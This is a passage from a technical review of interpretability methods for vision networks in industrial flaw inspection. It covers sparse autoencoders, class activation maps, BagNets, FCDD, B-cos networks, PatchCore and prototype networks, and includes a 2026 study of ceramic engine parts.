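Whether the texture bias helps an inspection depends on the flaw. On leather, cloth or brushed metal, many flaws are local disturbances of a regular texture, and a network that is sensitive to texture should detect them well. The bias is more likely to hurt where acceptance depends on shape. A crack and a machining mark may look alike in a small region and differ mainly in the path they follow, and a limit on crack length concerns size, not texture. A harmless change of texture, such as a new surface finish, could also trigger false alarms. These are inferences from an experiment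 on photographs of animals and objects, which included no industrial flaws.

The training task also matters. In *Network Dissection*, AlexNet networks trained without human labels developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. An anomaly detector that uses features learned without labels might therefore be better suited to finding faults in cloth than to finding misshapen components, though those networks are now very old.

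### Meaning spread across several units

The unit measurements all rely on the assumption that a network stores one feature per unit, but the rotation experiment shows that it needn't. Suppose one unit holds the pore signal plus the edge signal, and another holds the pore signal minus the edge signal. Neither unit has a clear meaning, but adding them gives twice the pore signal, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the edge signal. Both units would score as uninterpretable in a test of single units, although the network separates pores from edges perfectly.

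A network can even store more features than it has units, an arrangement known as superposition. Two units can hold three features if each feature has its own direction:

- pore: (1, 0)
- crack: (−0.5, 0.87)
- part edge: (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is calculated by multiplying each of the two units' values by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. If only a pore is present, the readings are 1 for the pore and 0 for the others. If a pore and a crack are both present, the units' values are (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two features reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features occur together, and a pore beside a crack at the edge of a part would be a hard case.

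Sparse autoencoders try to recover such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained on the internal numbers of the first. As *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) sets out, it turns a list of internal numbers h into a much longer list of features z, then reconstructs h from z. In slightly simplified notation,

z = max(0, W(h − b))

and training minimises

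‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|z|

where W and b are learned and ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active for each image, and λ sets the balance. The method doesn't depend on convolution, which makes it a rival to architectural priors as a way to obtain readable features.

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to transformers in particular. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains the autoencoder on a vision transformer's activations for randomly chosen tiles, and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score for how closely a feature corresponds to a single concept, and concludes that autoencoder features are easier to interpret than the model's original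 units. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds new sparsity penalties to autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features active.

The method seems to help more when the original units are harder to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automated score to autoencoders trained on two convolutional networks. In a GoogLeNet layer with an average score of 0.912, the new features scored about the same as the original units. In a ResNet-50 layer with an average of 0.854, the score rose to as much as 0.922, but the autoencoder had ten times as many features as the layer had units, so the auditor would have many more features to interpret.

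Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images or tiles that activate it most, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that this can fail when a feature isn't confined to one place. In a transformer, something elsewhere in the image may activate a feature at one tile, whereas small receptive fields confine the cause to a known region. Locality therefore still helps when researchers look for directions instead of single units.

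Sparse autoencoders also provide a post-hoc explanation. The original network computes its decision from its activations h, while the auditor studies the autoencoder's features z, which never reconstruct h perfectly. The lost information could include the response to a rare flaw, since rare flaws contribute little to the average error that training minimises.

### Testing units on inspection images

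None of these studies measured how well people understand units on inspection images. The closest evidence comes from Peña Corredor and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 grouped flaws with healthy edges. They analyzed the 2,048 features as a whole, so some individual features might still separate flaws from healthy edges.

The existing tools would need changes before they could answer this question. *Network Dissection* would need outlines of pores, cracks, fibres and edges, but experts agreed poorly on the outlines of line-like flaws in the engine parts. DreamSim was trained on human judgments of ordinary pictures and may score two grey patches as almost identical when an inspector sees a pore in one and an inclusion in the other. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers automated measures of how clear a unit's theme is and whether the unit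 mixes several meanings. Its user study compared these measures with human perception, and a factory would need to repeat that comparison with its own inspectors.

The number of images is also a constraint, because the automated score uses the 200 strongest and 200 weakest images for each unit. The strongest 200 are the top 0.02% of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs but the top 5% of the 4,184 engine-part patches. Many of the patches used as examples would therefore be far less extreme, and the unit would probably seem harder to understand.

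A smaller test with real inspectors would not need a similarity model. In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, the auditor can calculate how much each final feature contributes to the verdicts and test only the most influential ones. Testing 20 features with 30 answers each would take 600 judgments. The patches that inspectors choose between should include faint flaws and healthy edges, because in the human study, success on extreme examples did little to predict success on other examples.

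## Can a model show exactly which regions produced its verdict?

If a network ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, an auditor can divide its score among the final features or among positions. Dividing it among positions produces an evidence map, an image showing how much each region contributed to the verdict.

### Splitting the score by position

Let f(p) be the list of feature values at position p in the final feature maps, N the number of positions, w the weights of the last layer and c its constant. The network averages the features and then weights them, so its score is

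S = w · ((1/N) Σ f(p)) + c

Averaging and weighting give the same result in either order, so the score is also

S = (1/N) Σ w · f(p) + c

Each position contributes w · f(p)/N, and these contributions plus the constant add up exactly to the raw score, before the network converts it into a value between 0 and 1. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) called the grid of values w · f(p) a class activation map in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*.

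Suppose a pore feature has a weight of 2, a part-edge feature has a weight of −1, and the map has four positions. The first position has a pore value of 3 and an edge value of 1, so w · f(p) is 5. The second has only an edge value of 6, which gives −6. The other two give 0. The mean is −0.25, so if c is zero and the network flags positive scores, it passes the patch despite strong evidence of a pore. The full map shows that the edge cancelled the pore, but many colour overlays display only positive contributions and would leave out the edge's effect.

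ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet already end this way, so they can produce maps without modification, but a finer map requires changing the network. Zhou and colleagues enlarged GoogLeNet's final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 by removing its last few layers, then added one new convolutional layer. They trained the network on category labels alone and drew a box around the largest region above 20% of the map's peak. A photograph counted as correct if one of the network's five best guesses had both the right category and the right box. With these changes, the error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, while the error for the category alone rose from 11.3% to 13.2%.

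Box accuracy is an imperfect measure of an evidence map. If a network recognises a dog by its head, an accurate map marks only the head, so a box drawn from that map is scored as wrong because it leaves out the rest of the dog.

### One strong cell among 49

The pooling method determines how much one small region can affect the score. Suppose one cell of a 7 by 7 map has the value 10 and the other 48 are 0. Mean pooling gives 10/49, or about 0.2, and max pooling gives 10.

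| Map of 49 cells | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One cell at 10, the rest at 0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Five cells at 10, the rest at 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Every cell at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With average pooling, the threshold must be below 0.2 to catch the flaw in the first row. At that threshold, a slight change of texture across the whole part also raises an alarm. With maximum pooling, any threshold between 0.2 and 10 separates the two cases, but the score no longer reflects how far the flaw extends.

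The last layer could make up for a low mean by multiplying it by 49, but that would multiply the noise too. If each cell has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a standard deviation of 1/7, and a flaw that raises one cell by 10 raises the mean by only 1.4 standard deviations. The maximum shows this flaw clearly, because the largest of 49 noise values is usually a little above 2. For a faint flaw that raises every cell by 1, averaging works better. The mean rises by seven standard deviations, while the maximum rises only from about 2.2 to 3.2.

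With maximum pooling, the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of cells, so finer grids have a higher risk. If each cell in a 49-cell image of a sound part has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the cells are independent, 4.8% of such images will contain at least one cell above the threshold.

Pooling also affects what the network learns. Zhou and colleagues trained the modified GoogLeNet with average pooling and with maximum pooling. The category errors were similar, at 13.2% and 13.9% respectively, but the box error was lower with average pooling, at 43.0% compared with 45.3%. They reason that with average pooling, the network raises its score by finding every relevant part of an object, whereas with maximum pooling only the strongest part affects the score. This favours average pooling when an inspector needs to see the full length of a crack.

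### Grid cells and pixels

The split is exact for cells of the final grid, but not for pixels. A ResNet-50's receptive field is so wide that one cell may depend on most of a 224-pixel photograph or all of an engine-part patch. A crack in the lower right of such a patch could in principle produce most of its score in the upper-left cell.

The central pixels usually have the most influence, so class activation maps often point to roughly the right place, but an auditor can't rely on this for a particular image. Software also enlarges the map's coarse grid to the size of the photograph and smooths it, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

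Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, raise this objection to class activation maps and solve the problem by limiting the receptive field. Their BagNets are ResNet-50 networks that replace many of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which combine only the features at a single position. Each final unit therefore has a receptive field only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A linear layer turns each unit's 2,048 features into evidence for every category, and the network averages this evidence over all positions.

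Each contribution now comes from a known window of the image. The windows overlap, so a pixel can affect several contributions, and a deep network still computes the contribution from each window. With a 33-by-33-pixel window, the auditor knows which 1,089 pixels produced a contribution but not which of them mattered most.

On ImageNet, BagNets included the right category in their five best guesses for 80.5% of photographs when using 17-pixel windows and 87.6% when using 33-pixel windows. The ordinary VGG-16 reached 90.1%. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second against 570 for a ResNet-50, because they reduce the resolution less.

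The small windows make the effects of distant regions additive. If covering one pore lowers the raw score by 3, and covering another pore more than 33 pixels away lowers it by 2, covering both lowers it by exactly 5. Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary networks for the same property. In VGG-16, regions more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little, but the interactions grew in deeper and more accurate networks. An auditor who tests one region at a time in such networks may therefore misjudge the regions' combined effect.

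The windows also make it easy to search for misleading evidence. Brendel and Bethge listed the windows that gave the strongest evidence for each category, including windows from photographs of other things. The network identified the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the anglers holding it. An inspection team could run the same search on defect-free parts to find the machining marks and edges that look most like cracks to the network.

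A BagNet can't use the arrangement of regions that are further apart than the width of its window. With 33-pixel windows, it classifies a 100-pixel crack by summing the evidence from its pieces, so an inspection with a limit on crack length would need a separate step that joins the pieces and measures them.

### Training the evidence map directly

BagNets learn from category labels, and the map is a by-product. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, made the map the thing that the network learns. Their method, fully convolutional data description (FCDD), uses only convolutional and pooling layers, which output one number φ(p) for each position of a coarse grid. The map and the score are

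A(p) = √(φ(p)² + 1) − 1

a = mean of A(p) over all positions

Training minimises the score a for normal images and −log(1 − e⁻ᵃ) for anomalous ones. A score of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if the image is normal and about 2.35 if it is anomalous. An anomalous image with a score of 3 adds only about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the map towards zero on normal images and upwards on anomalous ones.

The map has no negative values, so a sound edge can't cancel a pore as it did in the four-position example. The score also includes no constant from outside the map. But the score is still a mean, so a flaw that covers one cell of a large grid raises it only slightly.

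The method needs anomalous training images, which Liznerski and colleagues made for MVTec AD by painting small coloured blobs onto images of sound parts. The map shows exactly where the network's score comes from, but what counts as anomalous depends partly on how well the blobs resemble real flaws.

The map separated flawed from sound pixels with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92 over the 15 categories, compared with 0.89 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Results ranged from 0.98 on leather to 0.81 on pills. Adding one real example of each type of flaw, with its outline, raised the average to 0.96 and the pill score to 0.97. This took only three to eight flawed images per category, which many factories could supply.

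The hypersphere classifier has nearly the same training objective as FCDD but may use fully connected layers, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much the restriction reduces detection performance. In tests where one category of everyday photographs counted as normal and the others as anomalous, FCDD had an image-level ROC-AUC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and the hypersphere classifier had 0.96. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.94 and 0.97.

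Liznerski and colleagues also trained six smaller networks on MVTec AD with different receptive fields.

| Receptive field, pixels | 53 | 91 | 129 | 167 | 205 | 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level ROC-AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The maps located flaws best with the smallest receptive field. This is fairly direct evidence that local connectivity can improve an evidence map, but the comparison isn't clean because the wider fields came from larger filters, which also gave those networks more weights to train. Small fields didn't reduce detection in a similar test on CIFAR-10, where only the first layer's filters changed. The image-level ROC-AUC fell slightly, from 0.933 to 0.924, as the field grew from 18 to 32 pixels.

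The picture an inspector sees also depends on how the software enlarges and colours the coarse map. FCDD spreads each coarse value over the image with a bell curve, assuming that influence fades with distance from the centre of the receptive field. Changing only the width of that curve moved the pixel-level ROC-AUC between 0.86 and 0.92. If the software scales each map's colours to its own highest value, even a sound part has a bright red spot somewhere. An auditor should therefore check the coarse map, whose values add up to the score, as well as the coloured picture.

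### Contributions from single pixels

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced, divide the score among individual pixels. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products. The sum equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ, where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input and θ the angle between x and w, so cos θ is 1 when the input has exactly the same pattern as the weights. A B-cos unit scales its weights to a size of 1, written ŵ, and computes

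(ŵ · x) · |cos θ|^(B − 1)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2 and an input of size 10, the unit outputs 10 if the patterns match perfectly. If cos θ is 0.5, it outputs 2.5, compared with 5 when B = 1. If cos θ is 0.1, it outputs 0.1, compared with 1 when B = 1. Only a close match produces a high output, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the decision.

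For a given image, every factor |cos θ| is a known number. Each layer then multiplies its input by a known matrix, and the product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x), so

output = W(x) · x

Each pixel's contribution is its value times the matching entry of W(x), and the contributions add up to the score.

Many ordinary networks, including those that replace negative values with zero, can be written in nearly the same form. But their weights usually look like noise to a person, and the form has an extra term made up of all the network's constants. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in some networks this term accounted for most of the difference between the two leading categories. A map that omits the term could miss the main reason for the verdict, so they removed the constants from their convolutional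 networks.

A pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, so a black pixel, with a value of zero, contributes nothing. In a tomographic slice, this would remove the darkest pores from the map. To prevent this, Böhle and colleagues enter each colour value r twice, as r and as 1 − r, so a black pixel has a value of 1 in the second copy and can contribute.

These contributions describe how the network computed this particular score, but they don't predict the effect of changing a region, because W(x) itself depends on the whole image. For example, suppose a single unit with B = 2 has weights (0.6, 0.8) and inputs (3, 4). The inputs are proportional to the weights, so cos θ is 1 and the output is 5, with 1.8 from the first input and 3.2 from the second. If the first input becomes 0, the weighted sum is 3.2 and cos θ is 0.8, so the output is 2.56. The output falls by 2.44, although the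 first input contributed only 1.8. An auditor who wants to know whether a part would pass without a certain mark has to edit the image and run the network again.

To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues joined nine photographs of different categories into a 3 by 3 grid and measured what share of the positive evidence for each category fell within the photograph of that category. For transformers, they used 2 by 2 grids. The table lists this share as the localisation score, alongside the score that evenly spread evidence would get.

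| B-cos network | ImageNet accuracy | Difference from ordinary version | Localisation | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 points | 90.2% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5% | −1.4 points | 86.2% | 11% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 points | 69.6% | 11% |
| ViT-Base | 74.4% | −0.9 points | 74.6% | 25% |
| ViT-Base with four convolutional layers in front | 77.1% | +0.3 points | 86.5% | 25% |

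Integrated gradients, a common post-hoc explanation method, scored about 57% on the same B-cos ResNet-50 and 27% on an ordinary one. The B-cos versions of most of the larger networks trained in the standard way lost little accuracy, but ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose training recipe other researchers had carefully tuned for the original design, lost 5 points.

The last two rows are relevant to architectural priors. Adding four convolutional layers to the start of a transformer raised its localisation score by 12 points, and the maps also looked steadier when the team shifted an example image by a few pixels. The team suggests that the transformer mixes fewer unrelated tiles when it starts from more meaningful local features. But the maps don't fully account for either transformer's verdict, because the position codes added to the tiles don't come from the image.

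The test is much coarser than an inspection. It used only photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, and the team smoothed most of the maps over 15 by 15 pixels before scoring them. A high score shows that the evidence lies in the right photograph, but it doesn't show that the map can trace a crack one pixel wide.

An exact map can also be hard to interpret. Some of the B-cos networks used the borders of the image to raise the scores of all categories, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. Their maps correctly highlighted the borders but showed a viewer almost nothing about the object. Böhle and colleagues corrected this by changing the training targets so that the networks gained less from evidence against the wrong categories.

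### PatchCore and its memory of normal parts

PatchCore, the anomaly detector that ignores position in the tests of Efe and Temizel, does not learn an evidence map. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, designed it to compare each patch of a new image with stored patches from flawless parts. It works in five steps:

1. A WideResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, processes each flawless image. PatchCore takes features from its second and third blocks of layers, because earlier features are too generic and the last ones too specialised in everyday objects.
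2. At each position, PatchCore averages the features over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. It enlarges the coarser map to match the finer one and joins the two lists of numbers. A 224 by 224 image gives 28 by 28, or 784, patch features.
3. It collects the patch features of all the flawless images in a memory bank.
4. It shrinks the bank by repeatedly choosing the patch that lies furthest from those already chosen, which keeps rare kinds of normal patch that a random selection might drop.
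5. For a new image, it finds the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The largest of these distances is the basis of the image's score.

Suppose each patch has only two features, and the memory holds plain material at (1, 0) and a part edge at (0, 1). A test patch at (1.1, 0) is 0.1 from plain material. A second test patch at (3, 4) is 4.47 from plain material and 4.24 from the edge. If these are the only test patches, the largest nearest-neighbour distance is 4.24.

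Roth and colleagues multiply this distance by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is larger when the matching stored patch has few similar patches around it, because a match with an unusual normal patch is weaker evidence that the part is sound. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) more simply averages each patch's distances to its nine nearest stored patches, so one unrepresentative entry has less effect.

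On MVTec AD, PatchCore had an image-level ROC-AUC of 99.1% when it stored a quarter of the patches and 99.0% when it stored 1%. At the threshold that maximised F1, it made 42 errors on 1,725 test images with the larger set of patches and 49 with the smaller set. A factory with no flawed examples couldn't choose the threshold that way, so it should expect more errors. PatchCore's pixel-level ROC-AUC was 98.1%, well above FCDD's 92%.

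False alarms are a greater concern with 784 patches than with 49 cells. If each patch again has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 54% of sound images would raise at least one. Keeping that figure at 1% would require a chance per patch of about 1 in 78,000. Neighbouring patches are similar, so the real requirement is less strict, but the threshold must still lie far into the upper tail of the distances for normal patches.

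The auditor can see which patch had the largest distance, how large it was, and, if the system records where each entry came from, which normal patch was the closest match. An engineer can also correct the memory bank without retraining the network, as in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*. If the patch at (3, 4) shows a harmless machining mark, the engineer can add it to the bank.

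However, such corrections can hide flaws, because a new entry can lower nearest-neighbour distances but never raise them. In the two-feature example, a real flaw at (3, 3) is 3.6 from the nearest stored patch before the correction and 1.0 after it. An auditor would therefore need to review every addition to the memory and repeat the tests on known flaws.

The distance depends on the pretrained network, which is opaque. The auditor can split the squared distance among the individual features, but nobody has specified what those features mean for a casting or a weld. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by how well the pretrained features transfer to a new task. Even changing the image-resizing software can distort the distances.

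A patch can also depend on more of the image than the word "patch" suggests. Each of the 784 positions corresponds to a square of 8 by 8 pixels, but in a common version of the network, the receptive fields are 91 pixels wide at the end of the second block and 267 at the end of the third. Averaging over neighbours widens them to 107 and 299, so a patch near the centre can depend on the entire 224-pixel image. PatchCore can show which grid position produced the largest distance but, like class activation maps, can't guarantee that the cause lies within that square.

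### Testing whether the map moves with the part

If a part moves ten pixels to the right and the verdict stays the same, the evidence should also move ten pixels to the right. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this into a test. For an image x, an explanation method e and a set G of transformations g that leave the model's output unchanged, they compute

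Equiv(e, x) = average over g of sim(e(gx), g e(x))

Here e(gx) is the map for the transformed image, and g e(x) is the original map after the same transformation. Treating the two maps as vectors, sim is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other.

Suppose the original map is [0, 4, 1, 0] and the part moves one step to the right. The correct new map is [0, 0, 4, 1]. If the model produces this map, its similarity to the correct map is 1. If the map doesn't move, the similarity is 4/17, or about 0.24.

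Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that common post-hoc methods pass the test if the model is exactly invariant and the transformation only rearranges pixels, as a wrap-around shift does. Many methods also compare the image with a reference image that represents missing content, and the transformation must leave this reference unchanged. A uniform grey image meets that condition, but random noise does not. Gradient SHAP, which uses random references, failed the test. In one example, it gave clearly different maps for a T-shirt before and after a shift, although the model's output was exactly the same.

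The results were worse for models that were only approximately invariant. The researchers trained one network on randomly shifted images instead of building in the invariance through global pooling. Its predictions hardly changed under shifts, but its evidence maps changed considerably. Other networks were designed to ignore rotations and reflections. Their predictions stayed nearly invariant throughout training, but their gradients, which many maps rely on, lost their equivariance. An inspection team therefore can't assume that a model with stable verdicts also has stable maps.

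The same test applies to maps that are part of the model's computation, but strides limit how closely these maps can follow a shift in the image. A ResNet-50's class activation map has one cell for every 32 pixels, so a ten-pixel shift changes the cells' values instead of moving them cleanly. PatchCore compares patches with the same memory wherever they lie, and *AnomalousPatchCore* (2024) says this gives it some degree of translation invariance. However, its coarser features are 16 pixels apart, so even without border effects, its map is guaranteed to move correctly only for shifts by multiples of 16 pixels in each direction.

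An auditor could place a part with a known flaw in several positions and photograph or scan it in each, keeping the whole part in view against an even background. If the model's score changes noticeably, the model isn't invariant to position, and a change in the map may accurately reflect that. If the score stays the same but the map doesn't follow the flaw, the map is unreliable.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the map is right. A method that simply outlined the part would score 1, because the outline moves with the part, whatever the network had used for its verdict. The auditor also has to change the highlighted region, for instance by replacing the flaw with sound material from the same image, and check that the network's defect score falls.

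## Can a model justify a verdict by named examples or concepts?

An evidence map shows an inspector where to look, but not what is there. The highlighted region could be a pore, a scratch or the edge of the part. Two kinds of network are designed to identify it. Prototype networks compare the image with stored examples, so the explanation takes the form "this region resembles that known pore". Concept bottleneck models estimate properties that people have named, such as "crack present", and then calculate the verdict from those estimates alone.

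### How a prototype network reaches a verdict

Unlike PatchCore, which stores only flawless patches, a prototype network has examples of every class, and it learns its features and its prototypes together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

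1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each position holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, called an embedding.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and the embedding at each of the 49 positions.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the largest of the 49 values.
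4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. In one example, a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored woodpecker head and 4.4 to a stored wing. Each species has ten of these stored parts, called prototypes.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the embeddings and prototypes together. It rewards correct answers, draws some region of each image towards a prototype of its own class, and pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest region in a training image of the same class, so the network can display a real photograph for every prototype. The last stage adjusts the final weights and discourages reasoning by exclusion,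 such as "this isn't a sparrow because it resembles a finch".

With six base networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below the plain version to 2.9 points above it. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives the usual reasons for calling them interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The network's structure guarantees the first two, but not that the prototypes are meaningful.

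ProtoPNet's software shows a match by drawing a box around the top 5% of values in the enlarged similarity map, but a match labelled "head" may partly depend on pixels outside that box. Class activation maps have the same weakness.

### Six prototypes for a ceramic engine part

The second network in the study of ceramic engine parts is a prototype network. Peña Corredor and colleagues at the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the aerospace group Safran published the study in May 2026. They kept their trained ResNet-50 up to its global average pooling, which outputs 2,048 numbers per patch, and replaced the last layer with six prototypes. Three represent sound patches (pure air, healthy matrix, and matrix with an edge next to air) and three represent flawed ones (pores, line-like flaws, and both together).

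An expert chose six training patches for each type, 36 in all. The team first set each prototype to the average of its six examples, but an average matches no real patch and can't be displayed. So they instead started each prototype at the example closest to the average.

The original design had no prototype for edges. In the ResNet-50's features, sound patches with an edge lay further from plain matrix than patches of pure air did. During training, the air and matrix prototypes merged into one prototype for uniform brightness, and sound patches with an edge ended up among the flaws. Adding a prototype for edges solved this. The expert also balanced the examples of each flaw type so that three of the six contained an edge, which keeps the network from treating an edge as evidence of a flaw.

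Named prototypes made this fault easier to diagnose, because the team could see that "air" and "matrix" no longer meant different things. But the repair worked only because someone recognised the missing category. A non-defective feature that nobody has listed, such as a drilled hole or a new fibre weave, would have no prototype, so the network might match it to a flaw.

Eight terms in the training objective do most of the work of shaping the prototypes.

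| Term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | rewards the right verdict | 0.1 |
| Pull | moves patches towards prototypes of their own class | 0.05 |
| Push | moves patches away from prototypes of the other class | 0.01 |
| Diversity | keeps prototypes of the same class apart | 1.0 |
| Entropy | lets a patch match more than one prototype of its class | 0.01 |
| Usage | discourages prototypes that no patch matches | 0.1 |
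| Anchor | holds each prototype near the expert's examples | 2.0 |
| Medoid | holds each prototype near its starting patch | 0.5 |

The weights aren't directly comparable, because the terms have different scales. The team found that the anchor term did the most to stop the prototypes from collapsing into one another. They chose the weights by trial and haven't yet tested how much the results depend on them.

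For a new patch, the network computes the squared distance to each prototype, divides it by 2,048 to get d², and gives the prototype a weight of e^(−d²/τ), where τ is a constant learned in training. Before a final calibration, the probability of a flaw is the flaw prototypes' share of the total weight. Suppose τ is 1 and a patch has these distances:

| Prototype | d² | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
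| Air | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Matrix | 2.0 | 0.14 | 7% |
| Matrix with edge | 0.5 | 0.61 | 33% |
| Pores | 0.7 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Lines | 1.5 | 0.22 | 12% |
| Pores and lines | 1.2 | 0.30 | 17% |

The closest prototype is the sound edge, but the three flaw prototypes together have 56% of the weight, so the network flags the patch. The team's maps colour each square by its closest prototype, so they would show this flagged patch as a sound type. An auditor therefore needs to see all six prototypes' shares of the weight.

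The displayed examples are also approximate. These prototypes move during training, and the team shows the patches nearest to them, whereas ProtoPNet's prototypes are exact copies of training embeddings. Most of the patches fit the intended flaw type, but a few isolated pores appeared among the examples of line-like flaws.

The network also compares prototypes with the patch only after global average pooling, so its explanation can be "this patch resembles patches with pores", but it can't show where in the patch the pore lies. Comparing before pooling would help little, because each position in the 2 by 2 final maps can depend on the whole patch. The team suggests moving the patch window in smaller steps and combining the verdicts from overlapping patches, which would outline flaws more precisely.

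### Five missed flaws or thirteen

The plain ResNet-50 made 17 errors on the 418 test patches and the prototype network made 18, for accuracies of 0.959 and 0.957. The two models differed much more in the kinds of error they made. The lower half of the table extends to the prototype network the earlier projection for 10,000 patches, 2.7% of them flawed.

| | Plain ResNet-50 | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|
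| Flaws missed in the test set, of 152 | 5 | 13 |
| False alarms in the test set, of 266 | 12 | 5 |
| Flaws missed per 10,000 patches | about 9 | about 23 |
| False alarms per 10,000 patches | about 439 | about 183 |
| Share of flagged patches that are flawed | 37% | 57% |

The prototype network would spare an expert about 256 unnecessary checks but miss about 14 more flawed patches than the plain network. At these thresholds, the plain network is better if one miss is worse than about 18 false alarms, which is very likely for an engine part. Like the earlier projection, these figures are only illustrative, because the team didn't sample the sound patches at random.

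The prototypes may not have caused the extra misses. The 95% interval for the prototype network's sensitivity, 0.868 to 0.959, overlaps with the plain network's, which starts at 0.936. But both networks classified the same flawed patches, so counting the patches on which they disagreed would be a sharper test. If the prototype network missed the same five patches as the plain network plus eight others, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be below 1%, assuming each disagreement was equally likely to go either way. If the networks had no misses in common, the probability would be about 10%. The published counts don't show which case is closer to the truth.

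The thresholds also differed, at 0.361 for the plain network and 0.511 for the prototype network. A lower threshold might catch some of the 13 missed flaws but also cause more false alarms. Because the two networks have nearly the same ROC-AUC, much of the gap could come from the choice of threshold.

The other plain networks in the study give another reason for caution. A ResNet-34 without prototypes also missed 13 flaws, and it raised 10 false alarms, while the ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 missed 5 each. Two ordinary networks can therefore differ by eight misses. Peña Corredor and colleagues describe the lower sensitivity as a small sacrifice for interpretability, but their data can't separate the effect of interpretability from the effects of chance and the thresholds. A fairer comparison would set both networks to the same sensitivity on a much larger set of flawed patches and count the false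 alarms.

### When a match doesn't look like a match

A prototype helps an inspector only if patches with similar embeddings also look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that patches with similar embeddings can look different to a person, and that patches that look similar can have different embeddings. They trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs with three base networks.

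In the first experiment, the researchers took a photograph in which the network had correctly matched the bird's head to a stored head. They then searched for pixel changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 that would move the match. People couldn't notice the changes, but the network now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity. It still named the right species, so an auditor who checked only the verdicts would have missed the absurd explanation. Such changes take a deliberate search, so a scanner is unlikely to produce them by accident.

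The second experiment is closer to factory conditions. The team saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in the image. The trained networks found strong matches in compressed test photographs of those species. When the team supplied the uncompressed versions, which look nearly the same to a person, the matches became much weaker. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the networks had used the compression traces to recognise species. The explanations showed only parts of birds, so they did not reveal this reliance on compression. A similar problem could arise in inspection if most of the flawed examples came from one scanner and most of the sound ones from another.

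Hoffmann and colleagues found that data augmentation and training on deliberately altered images made prototype matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat. Their experiments show that the failure can happen, but don't measure how common it is in practice.

Even a stable match can be ambiguous, because a stored patch doesn't show which of its properties the network matched. An inspector may think the network matched a pore's shape when it matched only the darkness. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a separate method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, but this makes part of the explanation post-hoc again, which prototype networks were meant to avoid.

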